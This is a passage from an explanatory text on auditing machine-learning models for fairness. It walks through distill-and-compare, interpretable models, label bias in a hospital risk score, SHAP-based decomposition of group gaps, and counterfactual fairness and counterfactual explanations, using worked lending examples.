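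*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) uses two GAMs of the same kind as the EBM, which can fit curves. The mimic model predicts the opaque model's scores, and the outcome model predicts what really happened. Both use the same people and inputs, so the auditor can subtract one model's curves from the other's. If a short job history adds 0.5 to the risk of default in the mimic model but 0.2 in the outcome model, the scores overstate its effect on risk by 0.3. To make the comparison fair, the auditor first rescales the scores if they do not rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome, then refits both models on many samples of the data to see which differences are larger than chance would produce. The method needs only a dataset of scores, outcomes and inputs, so it works even when the vendor won't let anyone query the model.

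Tan and colleagues tested the method on two models whose workings were partly known. The first, a simple score for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, gave three points for one circumstance and one point each for two others. The mimic model recovered those points and gave zero to all the other inputs. The second, a Chicago police score, used eight of the 16 inputs in the published data. The mimic model gave almost no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

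On COMPAS, the two models agreed about the effect of prior offences but disagreed about several other inputs:

| Input | COMPAS scores compared with real outcomes |
|---|---|
| Race | Too high for African Americans, too low for white defendants |
| Sex | Too high for women, too low for men |
| Age 18–19 | Low risk in the scores, but among the highest in the outcomes |

The result for race is suggestive but doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. No mimic model reproduced the scores closely, and even a random forest, a more complex model, was typically off by about two points on a ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues also found that the mimic and outcome models tended to make their larger errors on the same people, which suggests that COMPAS uses information missing from ProPublica's data. If that information is correlated with race, the mimic model may be using race as a substitute for it. The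 outcomes may also be biased, since they depend on whom the police arrest.

Tan and colleagues deliberately include race and sex as inputs to their models, even when the opaque model uses neither. They argue that removing race from a model spreads any bias over correlated inputs, where it is harder to see. But a flat curve for race in the mimic model doesn't guarantee equal average scores across racial groups, just as a zero weight doesn't guarantee equal approval rates.

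### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One reason is that an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten.

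Readable models also have practical advantages. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their file. The rule list above needs only age, sex and prior offences, and its error rates on records from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS. A judge can also see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is and allow for that. COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know this. Rudin thinks, based on the documentation for COMPAS, that it would also be simple enough to read if its owner published it.

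The argument would be much weaker if readable models made worse predictions. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data with meaningful inputs, such as a loan application. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

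*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison with less favourable results, tested 16 kinds of model, including the EBM, on 51 datasets. The four best single models were neural networks and boosted trees, which add up many decision trees without keeping the inputs separate. Combinations of different models did better still. But the main ranking depends on how often one model beats another, not on the margin, so a readable model could rank low while losing by very little.

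The size of the loss probably depends on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that GAMs do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, but remain competitive on small tables. The choice of readable model also matters. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions such as repayment, so the lender would have to try several and compare the best with a black box. Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A stricter version would ban the black box if a readable model did equally well.

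People also can't follow many inputs at once. Rudin puts the limit at seven, give or take two. An EBM with 30 inputs has 30 curves and 435 possible pairs of inputs. An auditor can still check the curves one at a time, because each contributes separately to the total, but will struggle to picture how they combine for a particular applicant. Such a model is still far easier to read than a large language model, which has billions of weights and no short list of named inputs. But the study by Dervovic and colleagues shows that skilled readers can fail to understand even a small model, so it seems best to test readability on the people who will do the reading.

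### When the label is wrong

A readable model can still be biased, as Amsterdam found when it tested an explainable boosting machine (EBM) for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Reading a model also won't reveal a bad label, and neither will any other explanation. The best-known example of a bad label is in a health-care algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied at a large US academic hospital (*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, 2019).

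The hospital used a commercial risk score to choose patients for a programme of extra help for people with complex health needs. It automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

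The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker. They then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

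The algorithm did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination reduce the care that Black patients receive. The algorithm therefore underestimated their medical needs even though it predicted their costs accurately.

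If the developer had used an EBM, an auditor would have seen diagnoses, medications and past spending raise the score by plausible amounts. Distill-and-compare would probably have missed the problem too if the auditor had used cost as the real outcome. To find it, the auditor would have had to suspect that cost and need might differ, then fit the second model to a measure of illness instead.

To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% in the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% in the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first. Doctors' review did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled,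 and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

Often no better label is available. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) changes the inputs instead. The researchers took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, added an artificial advantage for men to the admissions scores, and trained models on the result. Some models used the application documents converted into long lists of numbers with no readable meaning. Gender could be predicted almost perfectly from these numbers, even though the researchers had left it out of the separate list of inputs, and the models reproduced much of the added bias. Other models used a language model's answers to hundreds of questions chosen by experts, on matters such as coursework and work experience. These models showed smaller gender disparities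 and selected stronger applicants, as judged by the original scores. However, the added bias depended only on gender. If real assessors also undervalue the kinds of work that women do more often, a model can learn that prejudice from a readable input such as work experience.

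## Tracing a disparity to the model's inputs

An explainable boosting machine adds up one number per input, so an auditor can read each input's contribution from the model itself. Most boosted trees and neural networks combine their inputs in ways that don't produce a separate number for each. If a late payment lowers a score more when income is also low, the auditor needs a rule for dividing the drop between the two inputs. Attribution methods provide such a rule, which can also divide a gap between men's and women's scores among the inputs.

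### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

The most common rule comes from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to share a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins the team, taken over every order in which the players could join.

For a model, the players are the inputs, and the total to share is the difference between one applicant's score and the average score. An input joins when the method uses the applicant's real value for it. Until then, the method fills in values from other applicants, runs the model on each version and averages the results.

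Suppose a model uses only income and years in the current job to predict the probability of repayment. Its average prediction is 0.80, and its prediction for one woman is 0.72. The average prediction is 0.84 with only her income filled in, and 0.70 with only the years in her current job filled in.

| Order of joining | Change from income | Change from years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then years | +0.04 | −0.12 |
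| Years, then income | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Average | +0.03 | −0.11 |

Her short job history lowered her score by 0.11 and her income raised it by 0.03, which together make up the difference of 0.08 between her score and the average. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when the method uses the applicant's real values only for those inputs. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one of the other two, and 1/3 when S contains both.

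SHAP is a family of methods for calculating these values, and also the name of a free Python library. A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion possible sets of inputs, so SHAP usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Linear models have the simplest shortcut. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the SHAP value of input i as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

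LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the other widely used method. It makes many slightly altered copies of one application, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting the most similar copies most heavily. The linear model's weights show how the score responds to small changes in that application. The weights don't have to add up to the score, so LIME can't split a gap in scores exactly among the inputs.

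### From one applicant to a gap between groups

To divide a gap in mean scores between men and women among the model's inputs, an auditor averages each input's SHAP values separately for each group and subtracts one average from the other. Each person's SHAP values add up to their score minus the same overall average, so these differences add up to the gap. In a linear model, such as the lender's first logistic regression, each difference equals the input's weight times the difference in its group means.

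Suppose the example lender refits its logistic regression on new records, this time standardising the inputs so that one unit of each is one standard deviation.

| Input | Weight | Men's mean minus women's | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Years in current job | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Late payments | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.12 |
| Total | | | 0.14 |

Men score 0.14 higher than women on average, in log-odds. Income adds about 0.20 to this gap, while late payments narrow it because men in these records pay late more often, which lowers their scores. When contributions have opposite signs, reporting them in log-odds is clearer than using percentages, which would attribute 143% of the gap to income.

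If the lender ignored income and kept the other weights, women would score 0.06 higher than men. A retrained model would have different weights, though.

Economists have used a similar calculation, the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, since 1973. It fits a separate regression to each group, then splits the gap between their average outcomes into a part due to differences in the groups' inputs and a part due to differences in how those inputs relate to the outcome. The second part is zero when one model scores everyone. It would matter in an audit of the lender's staff, who might hold a short job history against women more than against men.

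With two regressions, the auditor must choose which group's weights to apply to the difference in inputs. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that this choice can reverse the conclusion. They compared deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care records. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one part of the disparity in 27 subsets with linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a large neural network for tables. Most of these reversals were not statistically significant at the 5% level, but 19 of those with TabPFN and two of those with linear regression were. In one subset, the patients' condition on admission raised men's mortality by 2.1 percentage points if women were the reference group, and lowered it by 0.7 points if men were, though the second figure could be due to chance.

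*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) extends the decomposition to any model. Its method is related to the Shapley value and averages the results for the two reference groups. Quintero and colleagues object to this kind of averaging because it hides the disagreement when the two results have opposite signs. They recommend reporting both results, which seems safer because a reader can always calculate the average.

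### Seven simulated scenarios

A split is hard to check on real data because nobody knows the true causes of the gap. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in the library's documentation, therefore simulates 10,000 borrowers, about half of them women. Four hidden traits, such as income stability and spending restraint, determine how good a customer each person is, and the worst 40% default. A boosted-tree model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Men and women are equally good customers, so any gap in predicted risk must come from an error.

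| Scenario | Error or input added | Women's average predicted risk | Inputs responsible, according to SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Same as men's | None |
| B | Women's reported income is up to $30,000 too low | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Some of women's late payments are missing | Lower | Late payments |
| D | Women's recorded default rate is 30%, not 40% | Same | None |
| E | As D, plus a "brand X purchase score" that correlates with sex | Lower | Purchase score |
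| F | As E, plus women's job histories are up to two years too short | Same | Purchase score lowers women's risk, job history raises it |
| G | As F, plus sex as an input | Lower | Sex lowers women's risk, job history raises it |

In A to C, the method works as intended. In D, the labels are wrong, but neither the gap nor the attributions reveal it. None of the four inputs is related to sex, so the model cannot treat women differently and spreads the error over everyone. In E, the purchase score acts as a proxy for sex, so a gap appears, and SHAP attributes it to that score. But the score is accurate, so a lender that dropped it would remove the gap without correcting the labels.

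Scenario F shows why it can be worth splitting a gap of zero among the model's inputs. The missing defaults make women look safer and the shortened job histories make them look riskier. These errors roughly cancel on average, but not for each woman. A woman who doesn't shop at brand X is still hurt by the job-history error and gets little of the benefit from the missing defaults.

In G, the lender adds sex as an input to diagnose the problem and does not intend to use the model on applicants. All of the disparity previously attributed to the purchase score moves to sex, while the part attributed to job history stays there. The SHAP article concludes that bad labels caused the purchase score's part and bad measurement caused the job history's part.

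That conclusion is a little too simple. If the labels were correct and only the job histories were wrong, a woman with five recorded years would really have about six, so she would be a better risk than a man with five recorded years. A model given her sex as an input would learn to correct for this, and the correction would appear as an attribution to sex. Some of what moved in G may be this kind of correction. With real borrowers, an attribution to sex could also reflect a true difference in default rates, which the simulation rules out by design.

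Scenario B is similarly ambiguous. An auditor sees that reported income raises women's predicted risk. If the figures for women are too low, the lender should correct them, which would make the model more accurate and more equal. If women really earn less, the lender has to decide how to treat a real difference in risk. The attributions are the same in both cases because the model receives the same numbers, so the lender needs evidence from outside the model, such as payslips for a sample of men and women, to find out which is true.

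The simulation is also easier than most real cases. Each of its trees makes only one split, so the model has no interactions between inputs for SHAP to divide among them.

### Splitting a gap in decisions

In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) apply the Shapley formula directly to the demographic parity gap, which is a gap in approvals rather than in average log-odds. Here v(S) is the gap when everyone keeps their own values for the inputs in S and receives values drawn at random from the whole population for the rest. This gap is zero when S is empty and equals the model's full gap when S contains every input.

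They calculate this by replacing each person's output f(x) with f(x)/P(man) for men and −f(x)/P(woman) for women, where P is the group's share of the population. The average over everyone is then the men's mean minus the women's. Because this only multiplies each person's SHAP values by a constant, the parts are the same as those from averaging by group, provided f is the same output. If f is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the parts add up to the difference in selection rates, such as the 0.15 difference between the lender's original rates of 0.50 and 0.35. The method also works for other criteria. For example, an auditor could split a gap in true positive rates by including only people who repaid.

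Begley and colleagues tried this on Adult, a public set of US census records often used to test fairness methods. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Marital status contributed more to the model's accuracy than any other input and also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. The calculation can show a lender how much such an input adds to accuracy and to the gap, but not whether using it is legitimate.

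Some of these parts could be due to luck in the sample. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues provide a significance test, which they applied to the same census data. They used a model with four inputs and split the gap in true positive rates. Their method first divides the model's overall true positive rate into a share for men and a share for women, then divides each share among the inputs. If Cₘ and C_w are an input's contributions to the men's and women's shares, the test statistic is

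Z = (Cₘ − C_w)/√[Var(Cₘ) + Var(C_w) − 2Cov(Cₘ, C_w)]

An auditor reads Z in the same way as in the test for selection rates. The covariance is there because the same sample produces both contributions. The paper reports its results relative to a random classifier's rate of 0.5. In percentage points, they are:

| Input | Part of the gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 18 to 25 |
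| Hours worked per week | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Years of education | 3 | −2 to 8 |
| Marital status | −15 | −22 to −8 |
| Total | 24 | 20 to 28 |

The result for education could easily be due to chance. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also repeated the test with four other rules for dividing a total. They count an input as a source of unfairness only if at least three of the five rules agree. Testing all five took about eight minutes on a supercomputer node. Resampling the data 1,000 times led to the same conclusions but took more than an hour for each rule.

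Marital status widens the gap in the analysis by Begley and colleagues and narrows it in this one. The two results are compatible because the models have different inputs, and the first gap is in selection rates while the second is in true positive rates. An auditor who reports that marital status disadvantages women therefore has to specify which gap and which model the finding applies to.

### When every part is zero

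Dividing the difference between two groups' average scores among the model's inputs can miss a disparity completely. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Beyond Demographic Parity*. The score is X₁ − X₂, and each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. One group contains the people whose two inputs are equal, and the other contains everyone else. Each input has the same average in both groups, as does the score, so the method attributes no difference to either input. Yet everyone in the first group scores 0, while everyone in the second scores 1 or −1.

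| X₁ | X₂ | Score | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Equal |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Equal |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Different |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Different |

X₁ and X₂ each equal 1 for half of the people in each group, so each input's average attribution is the same across groups. Neither input contributes to the gap in mean scores, which is zero. But if a lender approved everyone with a score above 0.5, it would approve half of the people whose inputs differ and nobody whose inputs are equal.

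Mougan and colleagues propose a stricter standard called equal treatment, which requires a person's attributions, taken together, to be statistically independent of their group. To test for it, an auditor calculates SHAP values for people the model was not trained on, then trains a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from those values. The auditor measures the inspector's AUC on another set of people. The AUC is the probability that the inspector gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. If treatment is equal, the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, so a value significantly above 0.5 is evidence of unequal treatment. The inspector's weights show which inputs are responsible.

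The inspector must be flexible enough to find the patterns in the attributions that distinguish the groups. In the counterexample, a decision tree could identify everyone's group from the two attributions together, for an AUC of 1. A logistic regression, which Mougan and colleagues use in their main experiments, would score 0.5, because no weighted sum of the two attributions separates the groups.

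Training the inspector on the attributions rather than the inputs avoids false alarms from inputs the model doesn't use. Suppose the lender's records included an input that differs between men and women but that the model doesn't use. An inspector trained on the inputs could still use it to tell the groups apart, but its SHAP values would all be zero, so it would not affect an inspector trained on the attributions. In simulations of this case, the attribution-based inspector's score stayed near 0.5, and it rose when the model did use such an input. On US census data on income, this inspector separated racial groups better than one given only the model's predictions, and education was a major source of the difference between groups. The test needs no labels, so an organisation can run it on a deployed model before any outcomes are known.

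Equal treatment guarantees demographic parity, but scenario F showed that a model can have parity without equal treatment. Equal treatment may be too strict to use as a pass-or-fail test. The example lender fails it only because men and women have different incomes and the model uses income. With enough data, most useful models would probably fail too, so the inspector's weights are likely to be more informative than whether a model passes.

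Another solution is to split a measure of the whole distribution of scores among the inputs. In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020) measure how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other group's. They count upward and downward moves separately so that the two can't cancel. In the counterexample, half of one group's scores have to move up by 1 and half down by 1, so the distance is 1 although the means are equal. The Shapley version of their method would assign half of that distance to each input. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who work at Discover Financial Services, note that lenders often choose a threshold only after building the model, which is a practical reason to examine all the scores.

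### Correlated inputs

The calculations so far fill in missing inputs with values from random applicants, regardless of the known inputs. This is the interventional version of the Shapley value, and SHAP's usual default. The observational version fills in only values that are plausible given the known inputs. The two versions give the same result when the inputs are independent, but the inputs to a credit model rarely are.

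Suppose a model uses only income, with a weight of 0.5, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with years in the current job. An applicant is one standard deviation below average on both. The interventional version assigns −0.50 to income and nothing to job history. In the observational version, given only her job history, her expected income is 0.6 standard deviations below average, which lowers her expected score by 0.30. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be added gives −0.15 for job history and −0.35 for income. The total is still −0.50, but the observational version assigns part of it to job history, which the model never uses.

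Researchers disagree about which version is right. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, a 2020 paper, connects the question to redlining, where lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Someone looking for such a proxy might want the explanation to attribute part of the score to race, even though race has no direct effect on it. The interventional version has its own flaw in that it runs the model on impossible combinations of inputs. If the lender added age as an input, the calculation might include a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job, a case the model was never trained to handle. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues prefer the observational one for risk management because of this flaw.

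Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. Using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then set the top ones to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking gave high ranks to some inputs that hardly affected the model. But the observational version did better on a simulated problem in cancer biology, where the aim was to find the genes that caused a response to a drug.

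The interventional version is usually better for tracing a gap, because the lender needs to know which inputs its model uses to produce it. The observational version can help find proxies. An auditor can include sex in the calculation even though the model doesn't use it, and a large attribution to sex suggests that the other inputs carry information about it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation check can also find this.

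### The protected attribute's own attribution

A low attribution for the protected attribute, like a low weight, doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, but many audits look only at that attribution. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a neural network on the Adult data with race as an input. Race had an average SHAP importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for years of education, yet the ratio between racial groups' selection rates was 0.564. The ratio is rough because the tool tested 500 people and divides every attribute into two groups, which suits race poorly. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that proxies explain the result.

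Begley and colleagues demonstrated the same problem by retraining their census model to suppress the influence of sex. The attribution for sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women only fell from 0.193 to 0.184, and the retrained model agreed with the original on more than 98% of cases. It relied on marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household) instead. Anyone who checked only the attribution for sex would have thought the problem solved. Adding up the attributions for all the inputs would still have revealed the disparity, because they sum to the gap.

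Sex can also have a high attribution when men and women have equal average scores. If the example lender adds 0.14 to every woman's score, the averages become equal, but sex then has a larger attribution than late payments or years in the job. When Begley and colleagues trained a model to satisfy demographic parity, it too used sex and relationship to offset the effects of marital status and other inputs. US lenders generally can't use sex this way. Miroshnikov and colleagues write that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out methods that explicitly use protected status in training or prediction.

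In their survey, Deck and colleagues sorted the claims researchers make for explanations into seven kinds. The vaguest is that explanations help to achieve fairness in general. Three others are that explanations help people report on formal fairness criteria, find the sources of violations, and reduce those violations. The last three, which are about people's attitudes, are that explanations inform judgements of fairness, make systems seem fairer, and help people apply their own ideas of fairness.

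The methods in this section support the claim about finding sources of unfairness better than the other claims, but Deck and colleagues warn that the answer still depends on which definition of fairness the researcher has chosen. They are more critical of using attributions to report on fairness. Besides the problem of proxies, they point out that treating a model as fair if it ignores the protected attribute involves a moral assumption. This treatment makes sense if differences between groups come from personal choices, but much less sense if they come from past injustice. Reducing unfairness by removing inputs with suspicious attributions has the same weakness. It can also do harm where another input means different things for different groups. If richer students can pay for coaching and retake an admissions test, the same score may indicate more ability in a poorer student, and a model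 with no input that distinguishes the groups will underrate the poorer student.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations make a system seem fairer. Some studies in the survey found that they do, particularly for people who had received a good outcome. But Deck and colleagues also quote research in which explanations helped people understand that the results were biased, and those people then rated the system as less fair. An auditor is better served by this second effect than by explanations that reassure people.

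## Changing a person's details to see whether the decision changes

A counterfactual test changes one detail of a case, such as the applicant's sex, to see whether the decision changes. This is easier to explain to people who have been refused a loan than an attribution, which divides the model's score among its inputs and means little to most of them.

### The flip test

In the simplest version of this test, an auditor switches the sex recorded on every application, reruns the model and counts how many decisions change. The example lender's first logistic regression would pass, because it uses only income, years in the current job and late payments. One applicant earns $45,000, has spent three years in her job and has never paid late. She scores 1.75, just under the threshold of 1.79, so the lender turns her down. Recording her as a man leaves her score at 1.75. No other applicant's score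 changes either, so the model would pass even if it approved men and women at very different rates.

Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, use a more general version of this test. They replace everyone's value for one input with a value drawn at random from the population and measure how much some quantity of interest changes:

influence of input i = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

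Here X is the real data, X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same data with input i randomised, and Q could be the share of women a company hires. The paper's example is a moving company whose software receives each applicant's sex and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. If randomising sex changes nothing and randomising lifting ability raises the share of women hired, the software relies on lifting ability. This matters legally because the company may be able to show that the job requires lifting.

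Datta and colleagues also trained four kinds of model on the Adult census data, with and without sex as an input. In the logistic regression, removing sex cut its influence from 0.036 to zero, but the disparity between men and women rose from 0.286 to 0.295. In the decision tree, the disparity rose from 0.302 to 0.377.

An auditor can also measure how much each input influences the gap between groups. In the census model, marital status influenced the gap between men and women more than sex did. In a model that predicted arrests, drug history was correlated with race, but randomising it widened the gap between racial groups. Removing every input correlated with race would have made that model's decisions less equal.

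### Changing proxies and matching people

An auditor can make the flip test more sensitive by changing the proxies along with the protected attribute. Women in the lender's records average two fewer years in their jobs than men, so the auditor might add two years to the refused applicant's job history. Her score rises to 2.05 and the lender approves her. But this result depends on which inputs the auditor counts as proxies and how much the auditor changes each one. The two-year gap is an average, and this applicant may never have taken a career break.

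An auditor can also compare each woman with a similar man. This works well for checking human decisions, such as those of loan officers who might treat two identical files differently. It doesn't work on the lender's model if the auditor matches people on all three inputs, because the model gives identical inputs identical scores.

Matching can also pair people who are less alike than they look. A man and a woman may both have five years in their jobs, but if she lost two years to a career break, she may be more like a man with seven. To account for this, the auditor needs a causal model, which specifies how a person's other details would differ if they had belonged to the other group.

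### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For a person with protected attribute a and other details x, they require

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other group a′. U stands for background factors that the protected attribute does not affect, and A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and letting everything it causes change too.

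The calculation has three steps. Assume for simplicity that sex affects only job history in the lender's data, and that being a woman shortens it by two years:

years in current job = U − 2 for women, and U for men

1. Infer the background factors from what the lender knows. The refused applicant has three years, so her U is 5.
2. Change her sex to male in the causal model, leaving U alone.
3. Recalculate her job history, which becomes five years, and run the lender's model on the result. Her score is 2.05, so the lender would have approved her.

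The decision changes, so the lender's model is not counterfactually fair. A model that used U instead of the recorded years would be counterfactually fair, because changing her sex does not change U. More generally, Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that the protected attribute does not affect.

Removing the protected attribute can make a model less fair by this standard. In an example from the same paper, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge people of that race. If it includes race in a linear model, the model can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race, leaving only the part due to aggressive driving.

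Kusner and colleagues tried their method on records of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and admissions test scores. In one version, they estimated how race and sex affected the earlier grades and test scores, subtracted these effects, and made predictions from what remained. The typical prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that only left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that also used race and sex. If their causal model was right, the loss of accuracy was small.

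That condition is hard to check. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that many causal equations can fit the same data, and that even experiments generally can't determine which is correct. At the lender, being a woman might shorten every woman's job history by two years, or it might shorten half of women's by four years and leave the rest unchanged. The average gap is the same, but the refused applicant's counterfactual job history would be five years in the first case and either three or seven in the second. The test also requires knowing each person's group, so it can't be applied directly when demographic records are incomplete, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out.

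Researchers also disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. If U has the same distribution among men and women, a model that uses only U will approve both groups at the same rate. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, rejects this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Parity alone does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, since a lender could choose men by reliability and approve the same share of women at random. A reliable woman would then have had a better chance as a man.

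### Direct and indirect effects

People may object to some of the ways sex affects a decision and accept others. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, described in detail in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020). The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but within departments the rates were roughly equal. Women had applied more often than men to departments with few places per applicant.

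A causal diagram of this case has three boxes, labelled sex, department choice and admission. An arrow from sex to admission represents the direct effect. Two more arrows, one from sex to department choice and one from department choice to admission, together represent the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, an analyst imagines changing the sex on application forms while keeping each applicant's choice of department the same.

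In the lender's diagram, no arrow runs straight from sex to the score, so the direct effect is zero and the whole gap is indirect. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe a method that divides such a gap among causal paths instead of inputs. Women's average score at the lender was 0.38 lower than men's. If career breaks and occupation explain the differences in job history and income, the division might look like this:

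| Path from sex to score | Average difference for women | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Career breaks, then years in job | 1.5 years fewer | −0.225 |
| Occupation, then years in job | 0.5 years fewer | −0.075 |
| Occupation, then income | $4,000 less | −0.080 |
| Total | | −0.380 |

An attribution method such as SHAP would combine the effects in the first two rows, because both reach the model through the same input. Separating them helps if the lender thinks it may consider occupation but shouldn't penalise career breaks.

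Calling a path fair can also hide discrimination. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) give an example in which loan clerks set interest rates by salary and race and ignore postcodes. A model trained on their decisions without race puts weight on postcode instead, in proportion to its correlation with race. If the bank has a legitimate reason to use postcodes, it might declare the path through postcode fair, and the model would keep reproducing the clerks' discrimination. Grabowicz and colleagues object that path-based methods don't limit how much a fair path can influence the decision. They propose removing the influence of race while keeping the influence of every other input at its original level, so that the model can't use postcode as a substitute for race.

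### The smallest change that would reverse a refusal

A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what would have had to be different for the lender to approve her. Despite the name, it has no direct connection to counterfactual fairness, as Fragkathoulas and colleagues note. It leaves her sex alone and searches for the closest application that gets a different decision:

x′ = arg min distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

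The refused applicant needs about 0.04 more points. Under the lender's weights, either an extra $2,100 of income or a little over three more months in her job would be enough.

Comparing these changes across groups can reveal a disparity that approval rates miss. Suppose a branch refuses three of its ten male applicants and three of its ten female applicants, for an impact ratio of 1:

| | Extra income each refused applicant needs | Average | Would be approved with $12,000 more |
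|---|---|---|---|
| Men | $5,000, $10,000, $15,000 | $10,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Women | $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 | $20,000 | 1 of 3 |

A group's average distance is called its burden, and here it is twice as high for women. The last column shows how often the same change works in each group when applied to everyone, which is the comparison made by FACTS (Fairness-Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups). Another method, PreCoF, compares which inputs change most often in each group's explanations. If refused women mostly need longer job histories and refused men mostly need fewer late payments, job history is worth investigating.

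Burden doesn't measure how many people a lender refuses. One variant takes the applicants in a group who would have repaid but were refused, adds up their distances from approval, and divides by the total number of applicants in the group who would have repaid. It rises when the lender wrongly refuses more people and when those people are further from approval.

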